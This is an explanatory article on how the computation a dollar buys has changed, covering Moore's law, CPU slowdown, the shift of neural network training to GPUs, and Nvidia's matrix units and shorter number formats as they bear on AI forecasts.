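# GPU and AI chip price-performance compared with Moore's law and CPU trends in AI forecasting

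## Moore's law, processor speed and computation per dollar

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It matters to forecasts of artificial intelligence because developers build current systems by training neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers. Training runs an enormous amount of arithmetic over examples until those numbers give useful outputs, and the total arithmetic is called training compute. The most training compute a developer can afford is its budget multiplied by price-performance. Forecasters who wanted to know when some level of AI would become affordable therefore often began by extending a past trend in hardware. The trend or reference chip they started from is the forecast's hardware anchor.

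Strictly, Moore's law is an observation about the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. People often also use the name for the falling cost of a transistor, the rising speed of processors and the growth of computation per dollar. This loose usage did little harm while all four improved quickly together, but since about 2004 their rates of improvement have diverged.

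Computation per dollar also depends on the type of processor. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, runs a few varied streams of instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, applies the same operation to many numbers at once. An AI accelerator is any chip used mainly for neural network arithmetic, including data-centre GPUs and chips built only for that work.

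### Transistors per chip

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the original observation in 1965 as research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, rather than the most that could fit on a chip. That number had doubled every year. *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* extended the line to 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

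*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), the opening chapter of a widely used computer architecture textbook, is the standard account of what followed. Transistor density historically rose by about 35% a year and chips also grew in area, so the number of transistors per chip rose by 40% to 55% a year. Hennessy et al. judge that the two-year doubling lasted about 50 years and no longer holds. They point out that on the old trend a microprocessor in 2022 would have had about 106 billion transistors, while Apple's M2 had 20 billion, about a fifth as many.

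The slowdown is real, but that factor deserves some caution because it depends on which products are compared. The previous edition of Hennessy and Patterson's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* made the same comparison for 2016 with an Intel chip and found a shortfall of a factor of ten. If chips were steadily falling further behind Moore's law, the shortfall would have grown over the next six years instead of halving, so much of the difference must come from the choice of chip.

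### Cost per transistor

A rising transistor count makes computing cheaper only if each transistor also gets cheaper. Chip makers print many chips at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the economist Kenneth Flamm uses this fact to split the cost into two parts. In Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, the identity is:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of silicon area × silicon area per transistor

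For decades, each new generation of manufacturing technology (a "node") cut the width of the smallest feature by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing cost per unit of area stayed nearly constant over long periods because manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers, so the cost of a transistor also halved with each node. It fell 21% a year while nodes arrived three years apart, and almost 30% a year once they began arriving every two years in the mid-1990s.

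Wafer size last changed around 2002. According to figures that Intel showed its investors, processing cost per unit of area then rose about 2.5-fold by 2014, but the area of a transistor shrank to 4% of its earlier value, so the cost per transistor fell by 89%, or about 17% a year. Flamm finds these numbers suspiciously smooth and suspects that Intel fitted a trend instead of averaging real production data.

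After about 2012, it is hard to establish even whether the cost of a transistor rose or fell. Nvidia and AMD, the main designers of graphics chips, complained publicly about manufacturing costs. They skipped a manufacturing node and waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move their graphics processors to a new one. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that Milind Shah of Google found that the cost of a transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which entered mass production in 2012, and has stayed flat since.

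Wafer prices make a flat trend plausible. Hennessy and colleagues put the price of a 2022 wafer at about $10,000 on the 7-nanometre node and $16,000 on the 5-nanometre node, so the newer node had to fit 60% more transistors into the same area to keep the cost per transistor the same. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives two conflicting reports of how much the 2-nanometre node raises prices over the 3-nanometre node. The lower figure would probably make transistors a little cheaper, while the higher one could well make them more expensive.

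A forecaster who assumed that the price of computing would fall only as fast as the price of a transistor would have expected that price to nearly stop falling in the early 2010s, just as neural networks began to advance rapidly.

### The speed of a CPU core

For thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and the extra speed produced no extra heat. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained this effect, known as Dennard scaling, in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move for each volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second. If every dimension shrinks by 30%, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the voltage can fall to 0.7 as well, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half of what it was. Twice as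 many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip runs 40% faster and gets no hotter.

It depended on lowering the voltage with every generation. Designers cut the voltage from 5 volts to just under 1 over about 20 years, but around 2004 they could not lower it further without making circuits unreliable. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1.4, so each transistor uses almost as much power as before. Because twice as many transistors fit in the same area, if the clock keeps speeding up, heat per unit of area roughly doubles with each generation.

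Clock rates rose by almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003, then stopped rising. In data charted by Hennessy and colleagues, the leading Intel server chip ran at 3,200 megahertz in 2003, and its counterpart in 2022 ran at the same speed, with short bursts at 5,100. Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors in 2004 and, along with the rest of the industry, began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

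Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of a task must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Programmers had written most existing software for one fast core and had to restructure it to benefit from more.

The table gives the growth rates that Hennessy and colleagues report for the fastest microprocessors on SPEC integer, a standard set of test programs. It also gives the doubling times those rates imply.

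| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Better manufacturing |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Faster clocks, and designs that run several instructions at once |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | End of Dennard scaling |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Limits to dividing programs among cores |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | Slower growth in transistor counts |

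Writers often put recent growth in processor performance at about 3.5% a year. That figure matches the previous edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, which had performance doubling every 20 years. The newer edition, which includes several more years of chips, raises it to 9%.

These figures also don't purely measure one core, because since 2007 the best scores have come from software that automatically spreads a program over several cores. The single-core rate is therefore harder to gauge and probably lower. Flamm's analysis of test scores for Intel's desktop processors provides a partial check. Integer performance rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third a year until 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Compounding the textbook's rates from 2005 to 2016 gives just under 18% a year, so the two sources agree well on the slowdown.

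Forecasters who relied on this trend could err in either direction. One who extended the 52% rate from 2003 would have expected CPUs to be about 150 times faster by 2015, but they became only about eight times faster. One who looked at CPUs in 2015 and concluded that hardware progress was nearly over would have underestimated progress in the processors used to train neural networks.

### Computation per dollar

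The basic unit for measuring computation on AI hardware is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

A chip has several FLOP/s ratings because its speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less accurate, but they need less memory, and their circuits are smaller and use less energy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the chip's throughput.

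Each rating is also the peak figure from the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves, and it is always below 100%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Nvidia calculates its peaks from a boosted clock rate that a chip can sustain only for a limited time, and memory has improved more slowly than the arithmetic circuits, which can leave those circuits idle until data arrives. Most published trends use peak figures because nobody has run the same realistic test on every chip since 2007. If utilisation has changed over the years, those trends misstate the performance buyers obtained.

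Price-performance then comes in two forms. One divides a chip's peak FLOP/s by its purchase price. The other counts the operations that a dollar of running time delivers:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 / hourly price

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Epoch AI puts its release price at $34,000, which works out to about 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If a developer rents one for $2 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation, each dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (990 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds per hour ÷ $2 per hour). The rental price and utilisation are round numbers chosen for illustration.

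Converting between a chip's purchase price and its hourly cost requires an assumption about how long the chip stays useful. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. An H100 that ran continuously for 3.9 years would cost its owner about $1 an hour in purchase price, before electricity, networking, buildings or profit. Assuming a shorter life or more idle time raises the hourly cost and so lowers the computation per dollar.

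The number format can change an answer just as much. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies about a hundredfold gain per chip. A hundred times the P100's FP16 peak of about 19 trillion FLOP/s is twice the H100's FP16 peak, so the comparison probably uses a shorter format for the H100 that the P100 lacked. With FP16 on both chips, the gain per dollar would be eight- or ninefold. Either figure is defensible, since developers did move to shorter formats, but a forecaster who confused them would start with a twofold error.

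### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors report growth per year and others a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. For a growth rate *g*, written as a decimal:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Growth of 32% a year means a doubling time of 2.5 years (ln 2 / ln 1.32 = 0.693 / 0.278). This is about the rate Epoch AI gives for the performance per dollar of AI chips since the early 2010s. A two-year doubling time means growth of 41% a year, and a four-year doubling time means 19%.

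Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in the result. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every four years grows 5.7-fold. Two forecasters who assumed these different doubling times but agreed on everything else, including the budget, would differ by a factor of 5.7 in the training compute they thought affordable after ten years, and by a factor of 32 after twenty.

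A forecast's result therefore depends heavily on which trend it extends, and on whether the hardware used to train neural networks followed that trend. This hardware could plausibly depart from the CPU trend, because most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large matrices, which divides easily into thousands of independent pieces. Amdahl's law limits such work far less than it limits ordinary software, so a processor with many slow arithmetic units could keep improving after single-core speed had stalled.

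## The move of neural network training from CPUs to graphics cards, 2007 to 2012

Between 2007 and 2012, many researchers who trained neural networks moved from CPUs to graphics cards, which shops already sold to gamers for a few hundred dollars. They published speed-ups of up to 70 times, while Intel measured an average of 2.5 times over a broader set of tasks. Much of the difference comes from how well each group used the CPU.

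### Why a GPU does more arithmetic

Much of a CPU core's area goes to circuits that do no arithmetic, such as caches, which hold recently used data close to the core, and branch predictors, which guess the next instructions so that the core doesn't have to wait for them. A GPU devotes much less of its area to such circuits. Its arithmetic units work in groups that share each instruction. When one batch of work is waiting for data from memory, the GPU switches to another that is ready, so it can work with small caches.

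*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared an Intel CPU, the Core i7-960, with an Nvidia GPU, the GeForce GTX 280. The CPU had 0.7 billion transistors, four cores and a peak of 102 billion FLOP/s in FP32. The GPU had 1.4 billion transistors, 240 simple arithmetic units and a peak of 933 billion FLOP/s, which gave it 4.6 times as much peak arithmetic per transistor. The GPU's peak assumes that each unit performs three operations in every clock cycle. If each performs only one, the advantage falls to 1.5 times. Moore's law describes growth in transistor counts, so it doesn't capture this difference.

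Neural network training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which suits the GPU's design well. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, and correcting those weights also requires matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. The GPU can compute each of the million entries in the result separately, and there are few branches to predict.

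### What CUDA changed

Until 2007, using a GPU for anything other than graphics required rewriting the calculation as a series of graphics operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes such programs as hard to write and debug. A few groups trained small neural networks this way in the mid-2000s, with modest speed-ups.

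Nvidia removed this obstacle in two steps. In 2006, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it replaced the separate circuits for different stages of drawing with identical cores that could handle a wider range of operations. In 2007 it released CUDA, a programming language close to C that let programmers write a calculation directly, divide it among thousands of threads and choose which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memory. Nvidia also supplied a library of matrix routines, so researchers didn't have to write their own code to multiply matrices on the GPU.

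### The early training experiments

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) compared a GTX 280 with a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU. Their CPU program used Goto BLAS, a highly tuned matrix arithmetic library. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data, on small patches of photographs. The table gives the time to process one million patches.

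| Network (input × hidden units) | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

These times include copying data to and from the card. Copying could easily take longer than the arithmetic, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights in the GPU's memory and sent over training examples in large batches. The GPU cut the training time of a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. Comparable networks in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

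Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to the GPU's more efficient handling of big matrices, but their timings suggest that they came mostly from the CPU slowing down. Between the second network and the fourth, the GPU's time per weight fell by about 13%, while the CPU's almost quadrupled. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed at its level on the second network, the speed-up on the fourth would have been about 19 times. Speed-ups were also smaller on other tasks, at about 10 times for networks made of many small matrices and 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, a different learning method.

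Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of graphics card to test whether an old algorithm needed only more computation. They trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and altered the images slightly on every pass so that the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier result, which used a more complicated method. The GPU ran the main training steps 40 times as fast as their 2.66-gigahertz Core 2 Quad CPU. Training took almost five days and would have taken about six months at the CPU's speed.

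In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. They used two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each and passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times in five to six days. The run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 30% of what the two cards could have done at peak speed in that time.

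CPUs were still used to train large networks in 2012, when a Google team trained one on frames from YouTube videos using 16,000 processor cores, according to Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls the use of many machines "scaling out" and the use of GPUs "scaling up", and notes that each had its own engineering difficulties. A forecaster in 2012 could reasonably have been unsure which approach would win.

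### Intel's comparison

Lee and colleagues at Intel tested claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They ran well-tuned versions of 14 kernels, the short routines in which demanding programs spend most of their time, on the GTX 280 GPU and the Core i7-960 CPU. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. It was almost 15 times faster at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use special graphics circuits, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at one physics calculation.

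The kernels that matter most for neural networks are matrix multiplication and convolution, which slides a small filter across an image. The GPU was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution. Its peak speed was nine times the CPU's, but when multiplying matrices it reached only 39% of its peak (364 billion FLOP/s), while the CPU reached 92% of its own (94 billion). Lee and colleagues also left out the time needed to copy data to the card, an omission that favours the GPU.

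Lee and colleagues argued that other researchers had reported larger speed-ups because they had often compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, or a fast GPU with a weak CPU. An earlier paper had reported a speed-up of 114 times for one fluid simulation. Lee and colleagues spread the CPU version over all the cores, reorganised its use of memory and used vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The GPU was then 5 times faster than the CPU.

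The same reasoning accounts for most of the gap between Intel's result and the neural network experiments. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that vector instructions could speed up their CPU program by at most four times and that spreading it over several cores was "not easy", which suggests that their baseline did neither. Using four-number vectors on four cores could in theory have made the program 16 times faster, reducing the GPU's advantage from 40-fold to 2.5-fold, which matches Intel's average by coincidence. Slow memory would have kept the speedup of a real program well below 16, but tuning could plausibly have removed most of the 40-fold gap.

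Raina and colleagues had a much better baseline. Their CPU had two cores and Intel's had four, and adjusting for this lowers the corrected speed-up from 19 to between 9 and 10. Efficiency probably explains the remaining difference from Intel's 3.9. By a rough count of operations, their CPU program reached less than a third of the chip's peak speed, even on the networks where it ran well.

Nvidia replied within days in a blog post by Andy Keane, its general manager of GPU computing, who in effect thanked Intel for admitting that its CPUs were up to 14 times slower than GPUs. CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs* quotes the post at length. Engadget's *NVIDIA thanks Intel for saying GPUs are 'only' 14 times faster* (2010) notes that Nvidia did not mention the average speedup of 2.5 times.

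Keane's objection that Intel had tested an old GPU was fair. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* dates the GTX 280 to June 2008 and the Core i7-960 to October 2009. The complaint that Intel had run the GPU code without any optimisation is harder to accept, because Lee and colleagues report tuning most kernels for each chip and using the best available code for the rest. Researchers with no stake in either company had also become more cautious. In *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010), Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues tuned three scientific computations for both kinds of chip and called their findings a small "wet blanket" on the enthusiasm for GPUs. Those computations involved irregular data, though, so the findings are a poor guide to neural networks.

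Keane's best argument was that few people could tune a multi-core CPU as well as Intel's specialists. He cited MIT students who got more than 35 times the performance from a GPU for the same effort. Intel's figure is the better estimate of how the two chips compare when experts program both, but the larger figures are closer to what an ordinary researcher gained by switching.

### Arithmetic per dollar in 2010 and 2011

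None of these speed-ups accounts for price. A simple comparison in dollars is between the GTX 580, the graphics card used to train AlexNet, and a leading desktop CPU released two months later.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580* lists 512 arithmetic units running at 1.544 gigahertz and a price of $499. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card's peak FP32 speed is 512 × 1.544 × 2, or 1,581 billion FLOP/s. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* gives the same peak after rounding and dates the launch to November 2010.

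The CPU is Intel's Core i7-2600K, which launched in January 2011 at $317 with four cores and a clock rate of 3.4 gigahertz (TechSpot, *Intel Core i7-2600K*). Its peak speed depends on which vector instructions a program uses. The older SSE instructions handle four FP32 numbers at a time, while AVX, an advanced form of SSE (Sandhu 2011, *Intel Sandy Bridge Core i5 2500K and Core i7 2600K review*), handles eight. With one multiplication and one addition per number in each cycle, AVX gives 4 × 3.4 × 8 × 2, or about 218 billion FLOP/s, and SSE gives half that.

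The table adds AMD's six-core Phenom II X6 1100T, using the shop price in Hardware Secrets' *Core i7-2600K CPU Review*.

| Chip | Price | Peak FP32, billion FLOP/s | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Advantage of the GTX 580 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | $499 | 1,581 | 3.2 | – |
| Core i7-2600K with AVX | $317 | 218 | 0.69 | 4.6 times |
| Core i7-2600K with SSE | $317 | 109 | 0.34 | 9.2 times |
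| Phenom II X6 1100T | $270 | 158 | 0.59 | 5.4 times |

The graphics card offered roughly five to nine times as much peak FP32 arithmetic per dollar of purchase price. The lower figure is the fairer measure of the hardware, since the higher one applies to programs that did not yet use the CPU's new AVX instructions.

Shop prices change the result only a little. Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review* (2010) found the card on sale for $550 to $590 on launch day. At $560, and with the Core i7-2600K at the $330 that Hardware Secrets found, the card's advantage over AVX falls from 4.6 to 4.3 times. A bigger problem is that the products aren't equivalent, since a graphics card comes with its own memory but needs a computer with a CPU, while a CPU needs separate memory and a motherboard. AlexNet was also trained on the 3-gigabyte version of the card, while the price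 used here is for the 1.5-gigabyte version.

In this period, the speed-up from using a GPU was still fairly close to the gain in performance per dollar, since the card cost only 1.6 times as much as the Core i7. The difference has since grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's top data-centre GPU of 2025 cost almost five times as much as leading server CPUs, so a speed-up measured between those chips would overstate the gain per dollar almost fivefold.

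### A jump in level and a faster growth rate

Switching from CPUs to GPUs raised the amount of computation a dollar could buy, but a buyer can make that switch only once. Afterwards, price-performance grows at whatever rate GPUs improve. If computation per dollar starts at *P* and doubles every *T* years, and a new type of chip multiplies it by *k*, then after *t* years:

computation per dollar = *k* × *P* × 2^(*t*/*T*)

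A forecaster who gets the doubling time *T* right but ignores the switch to graphics cards will underestimate computation per dollar by a factor of *k* in every later year. The forecast will then reach any given level of computation per dollar *T* × log₂ *k* years late. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the delay is about 5.5 years for a jump of 4.6 times and 8 years for a jump of 9.2 times. This delay stays constant, whereas the delay from an error in the growth rate increases every year.

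The opposite mistake is to treat the one-time jump as part of the ongoing trend. If hardware's computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and developers also switch to graphics cards that offer 4.6 times as much, computation per dollar rises about 18-fold (4 × 4.6) over five years. That looks like a doubling time of 1.2 years. Extending that trend for another ten years gives 340-fold growth when the true figure is 16-fold, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 21.

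The chips in this section fit a one-time jump in performance from switching to GPUs better than a lasting difference in growth rates. The GTX 280 had about nine times the peak FP32 performance of the Core i7-960, and the GTX 580 had about seven times that of the Core i7-2600K. CPUs kept up with the rapid improvement in GPUs on this measure because Intel doubled the width of its vector instructions. Two pairs of chips are too few to establish a growth rate, though, and CPUs were improving faster in peak FP32 than in the speed at which they ran ordinary programs, where progress had already slowed.

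The date of the jump is also less clear than its size. Some GPUs were already faster than CPUs in the mid-2000s, but researchers could make little use of them before CUDA, and many needed several more years to rewrite their programs. A forecaster using only chip specifications would have dated the jump too early, while one tracking only the computers researchers used would have noticed it after it had begun.

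## Matrix units and shorter number formats in Nvidia's data-centre chips

After neural network training moved to GPUs, Nvidia began redesigning its data-centre chips for that work. It added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one instruction. It also added circuits for shorter number formats. Both changes get more arithmetic out of each transistor, so a forecaster who only counts transistors will miss these gains.

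### Nvidia's leading chips from 2016 to 2026

The table gives each chip's peak rates in trillions of FLOP/s. The FP32 rates are for the ordinary arithmetic units. The other rates are for the matrix units, except on the P100, which had none.

| Chip | Launch | Price | FP32 | FP16 | Shortest floating-point format | Rate in that format | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | $5,700 | 10 | 21 | FP16 | 21 | 0.72 |
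| V100 | 2017 | – | 15 | 125 | FP16 | 125 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | $12,000 (in 2023) | 19.5 | 312 | FP16 | 312 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | $34,000 | 67 | 990 | FP8 | 1,980 | 3.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | $37,000 | 75 | 2,250 | FP4 | 9,000 | 8 |
| B300 | 2025 | $42,000 | 75 | 2,250 | FP4 | 13,500 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | – | 130 | 4,000 | FP4 | 35,000 | 19.2 |

*NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin 2018) gives most of the figures for the P100 and V100. The rates for later chips come from Nvidia's A100 data sheet, its page on HGX systems (which hold eight chips each), and its Vera Rubin specifications. Nvidia often advertises rates that assume sparsity, where at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. That assumption doubles most of the ratings, so the table uses the dense rates, which don't depend on zeros.

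The prices are rougher because Nvidia rarely publishes them for these chips and large customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI gives release prices for the P100 and H100. The other three prices are calculated from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures. For the B200 and B300, those figures are for the GB200 and GB300, closely related chips that Nvidia sells together with its own CPU.

Rubin is the chip Nvidia is shipping in late 2026. Systems built around it brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

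The measures in the table improved at different rates. Over the ten years from the P100 to Rubin, the FP32 rate rose 13-fold (doubling every 2.7 years), memory bandwidth 27-fold (2.1 years), the FP16 rate 190-fold (1.3 years) and the rate in the shortest format almost 1,700-fold (0.9 years).

### How a matrix unit works

An ordinary arithmetic unit takes three numbers, multiplies two of them and adds the third. Before it can do so, the GPU has to fetch the instruction, decode it and read the three numbers from its registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits. A matrix unit does the same preparation for a much larger piece of work. The version in the V100 goes through these steps:

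1. It reads two blocks of FP16 numbers, each with four rows and four columns, and a third block of running totals in FP16 or FP32.
2. For each of the 16 positions in the result, it multiplies the four numbers in a row of one block by the four numbers in a column of the other.
3. It adds those four products to the running total for that position.
4. It writes out the 16 new totals.

Each of the 16 positions in the result takes four multiply-adds, so the unit does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, in one clock cycle. To multiply larger matrices, the program cuts them into blocks and adds the blocks' products to running totals. The V100 has 640 of these units and runs at about 1.53 gigahertz, so its peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion FLOP/s.

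Most of the benefit comes from spreading the energy used to prepare each instruction over more arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), puts the energy for fetching and decoding an instruction and reading its inputs at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction does. The last column below is derived from his figures, which are for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process.

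| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic (pJ) | Energy for preparation (pJ) | Share spent on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four FP16 multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% |

An ordinary FP16 multiply-add therefore uses 31.5 picojoules. If the FP16 matrix instruction performs 64 multiply-adds, each uses about 2.2 picojoules, a fourteenth as much. Heat limits how many operations a chip can do each second, so using less energy on each one lets the chip do more.

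The V100 shows that matrix units and shorter number formats can make a chip's ratings improve by very different amounts. Larkin puts its training speed at 12 times the P100's, but this compares FP16 matrix arithmetic on the V100 with ordinary FP32 on the P100. TOP500's *Nvidia Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* adds that the V100 was only 6 times as fast as the P100 running FP16. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.25. Ordinary FP32 speed rose by a factor of 1.5 and the transistor count by about 1.4, from 15.3 billion to 21.1 billion, so a forecaster who tracked either of these from 2016 to 2017 would have seen nothing unusual.

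AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* calls the tensor core less flexible than an ordinary core. It helps only programs that multiply matrices. Neural network researchers could start using it quickly, though, because most relied on Nvidia's libraries for matrix multiplication and convolution, and Nvidia added tensor core support to them. The delay between new hardware and software that could use it was much shorter than for the first GPUs.

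### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

In a floating-point number, one bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more mantissa bits allow finer steps between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
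| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (more precise version) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8 (wider version) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published widely used estimates of the energy that basic operations need. Dally reproduces them next to estimates of circuit area. Both sets of estimates are for 45-nanometre chips.

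| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory | 640 | – |

Going from FP32 to FP16 cuts the area of a multiplier by a factor of 4.7 and its energy by a factor of 3.4. The saving is more than twofold because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP32 effectively has 24 binary digits and FP16 has 11, and (24/11)² is about 4.8.

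The energy used to move data to and from memory falls only in proportion to the number of bits, but reading one FP32 number from main memory takes as much energy as 170 FP32 multiplications. With FP16, the same transfer brings in two numbers, and the same memory holds a network twice as large.

That difference probably explains why halving the bits usually doubles a chip's rate instead of quadrupling it. The multipliers shrink by more than half, but the wires and registers that feed them carry about the same number of bits per cycle. Designers can change this ratio by adding circuits for one format. On the B300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, and on Rubin, FP8 is more than four times as fast as FP16.

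### How training works with short formats

Inference, which means running a trained network, tolerates short number formats fairly well because rounding errors don't build up from one use to the next. Training tolerates them less well because it makes many tiny corrections to the weights, which a short format can round away.

Suppose a weight stored in FP16 equals 1. The next larger FP16 number is about 1.001, so adding a correction of 0.0001 leaves the weight at 1. After a thousand such corrections the weight should be 1.1, but it's still 1. Researchers at Baidu and Nvidia described the usual remedy in 2017. The program keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32 and adds the corrections to that copy. Before each step, it makes an FP16 copy for the matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all the arithmetic.

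They also used a technique called loss scaling to handle numbers too small for FP16 to represent. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the weight's correction. FP16 rounds a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero. All the gradients are calculated from the loss, a single measure of the network's error, so multiplying the loss by 1,024 multiplies every gradient by 1,024. The gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. The program then divides the gradients by 1,024 in FP32 before correcting the master copy of the weights.

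BF16 makes loss scaling largely unnecessary because it has the same range as FP32, though with less precision. Google introduced it for its own AI chips, and Nvidia added it to the A100, where it runs at the same speed as FP16. The A100 also introduced TF32, which let programs written for FP32 use the matrix units with few or no changes. TF32's peak of 156 trillion FLOP/s was eight times the chip's ordinary FP32 rate.

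The range of FP8 is too narrow for one scaling factor to suit a whole network, so programs give each matrix, or each part of a matrix, its own factor. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

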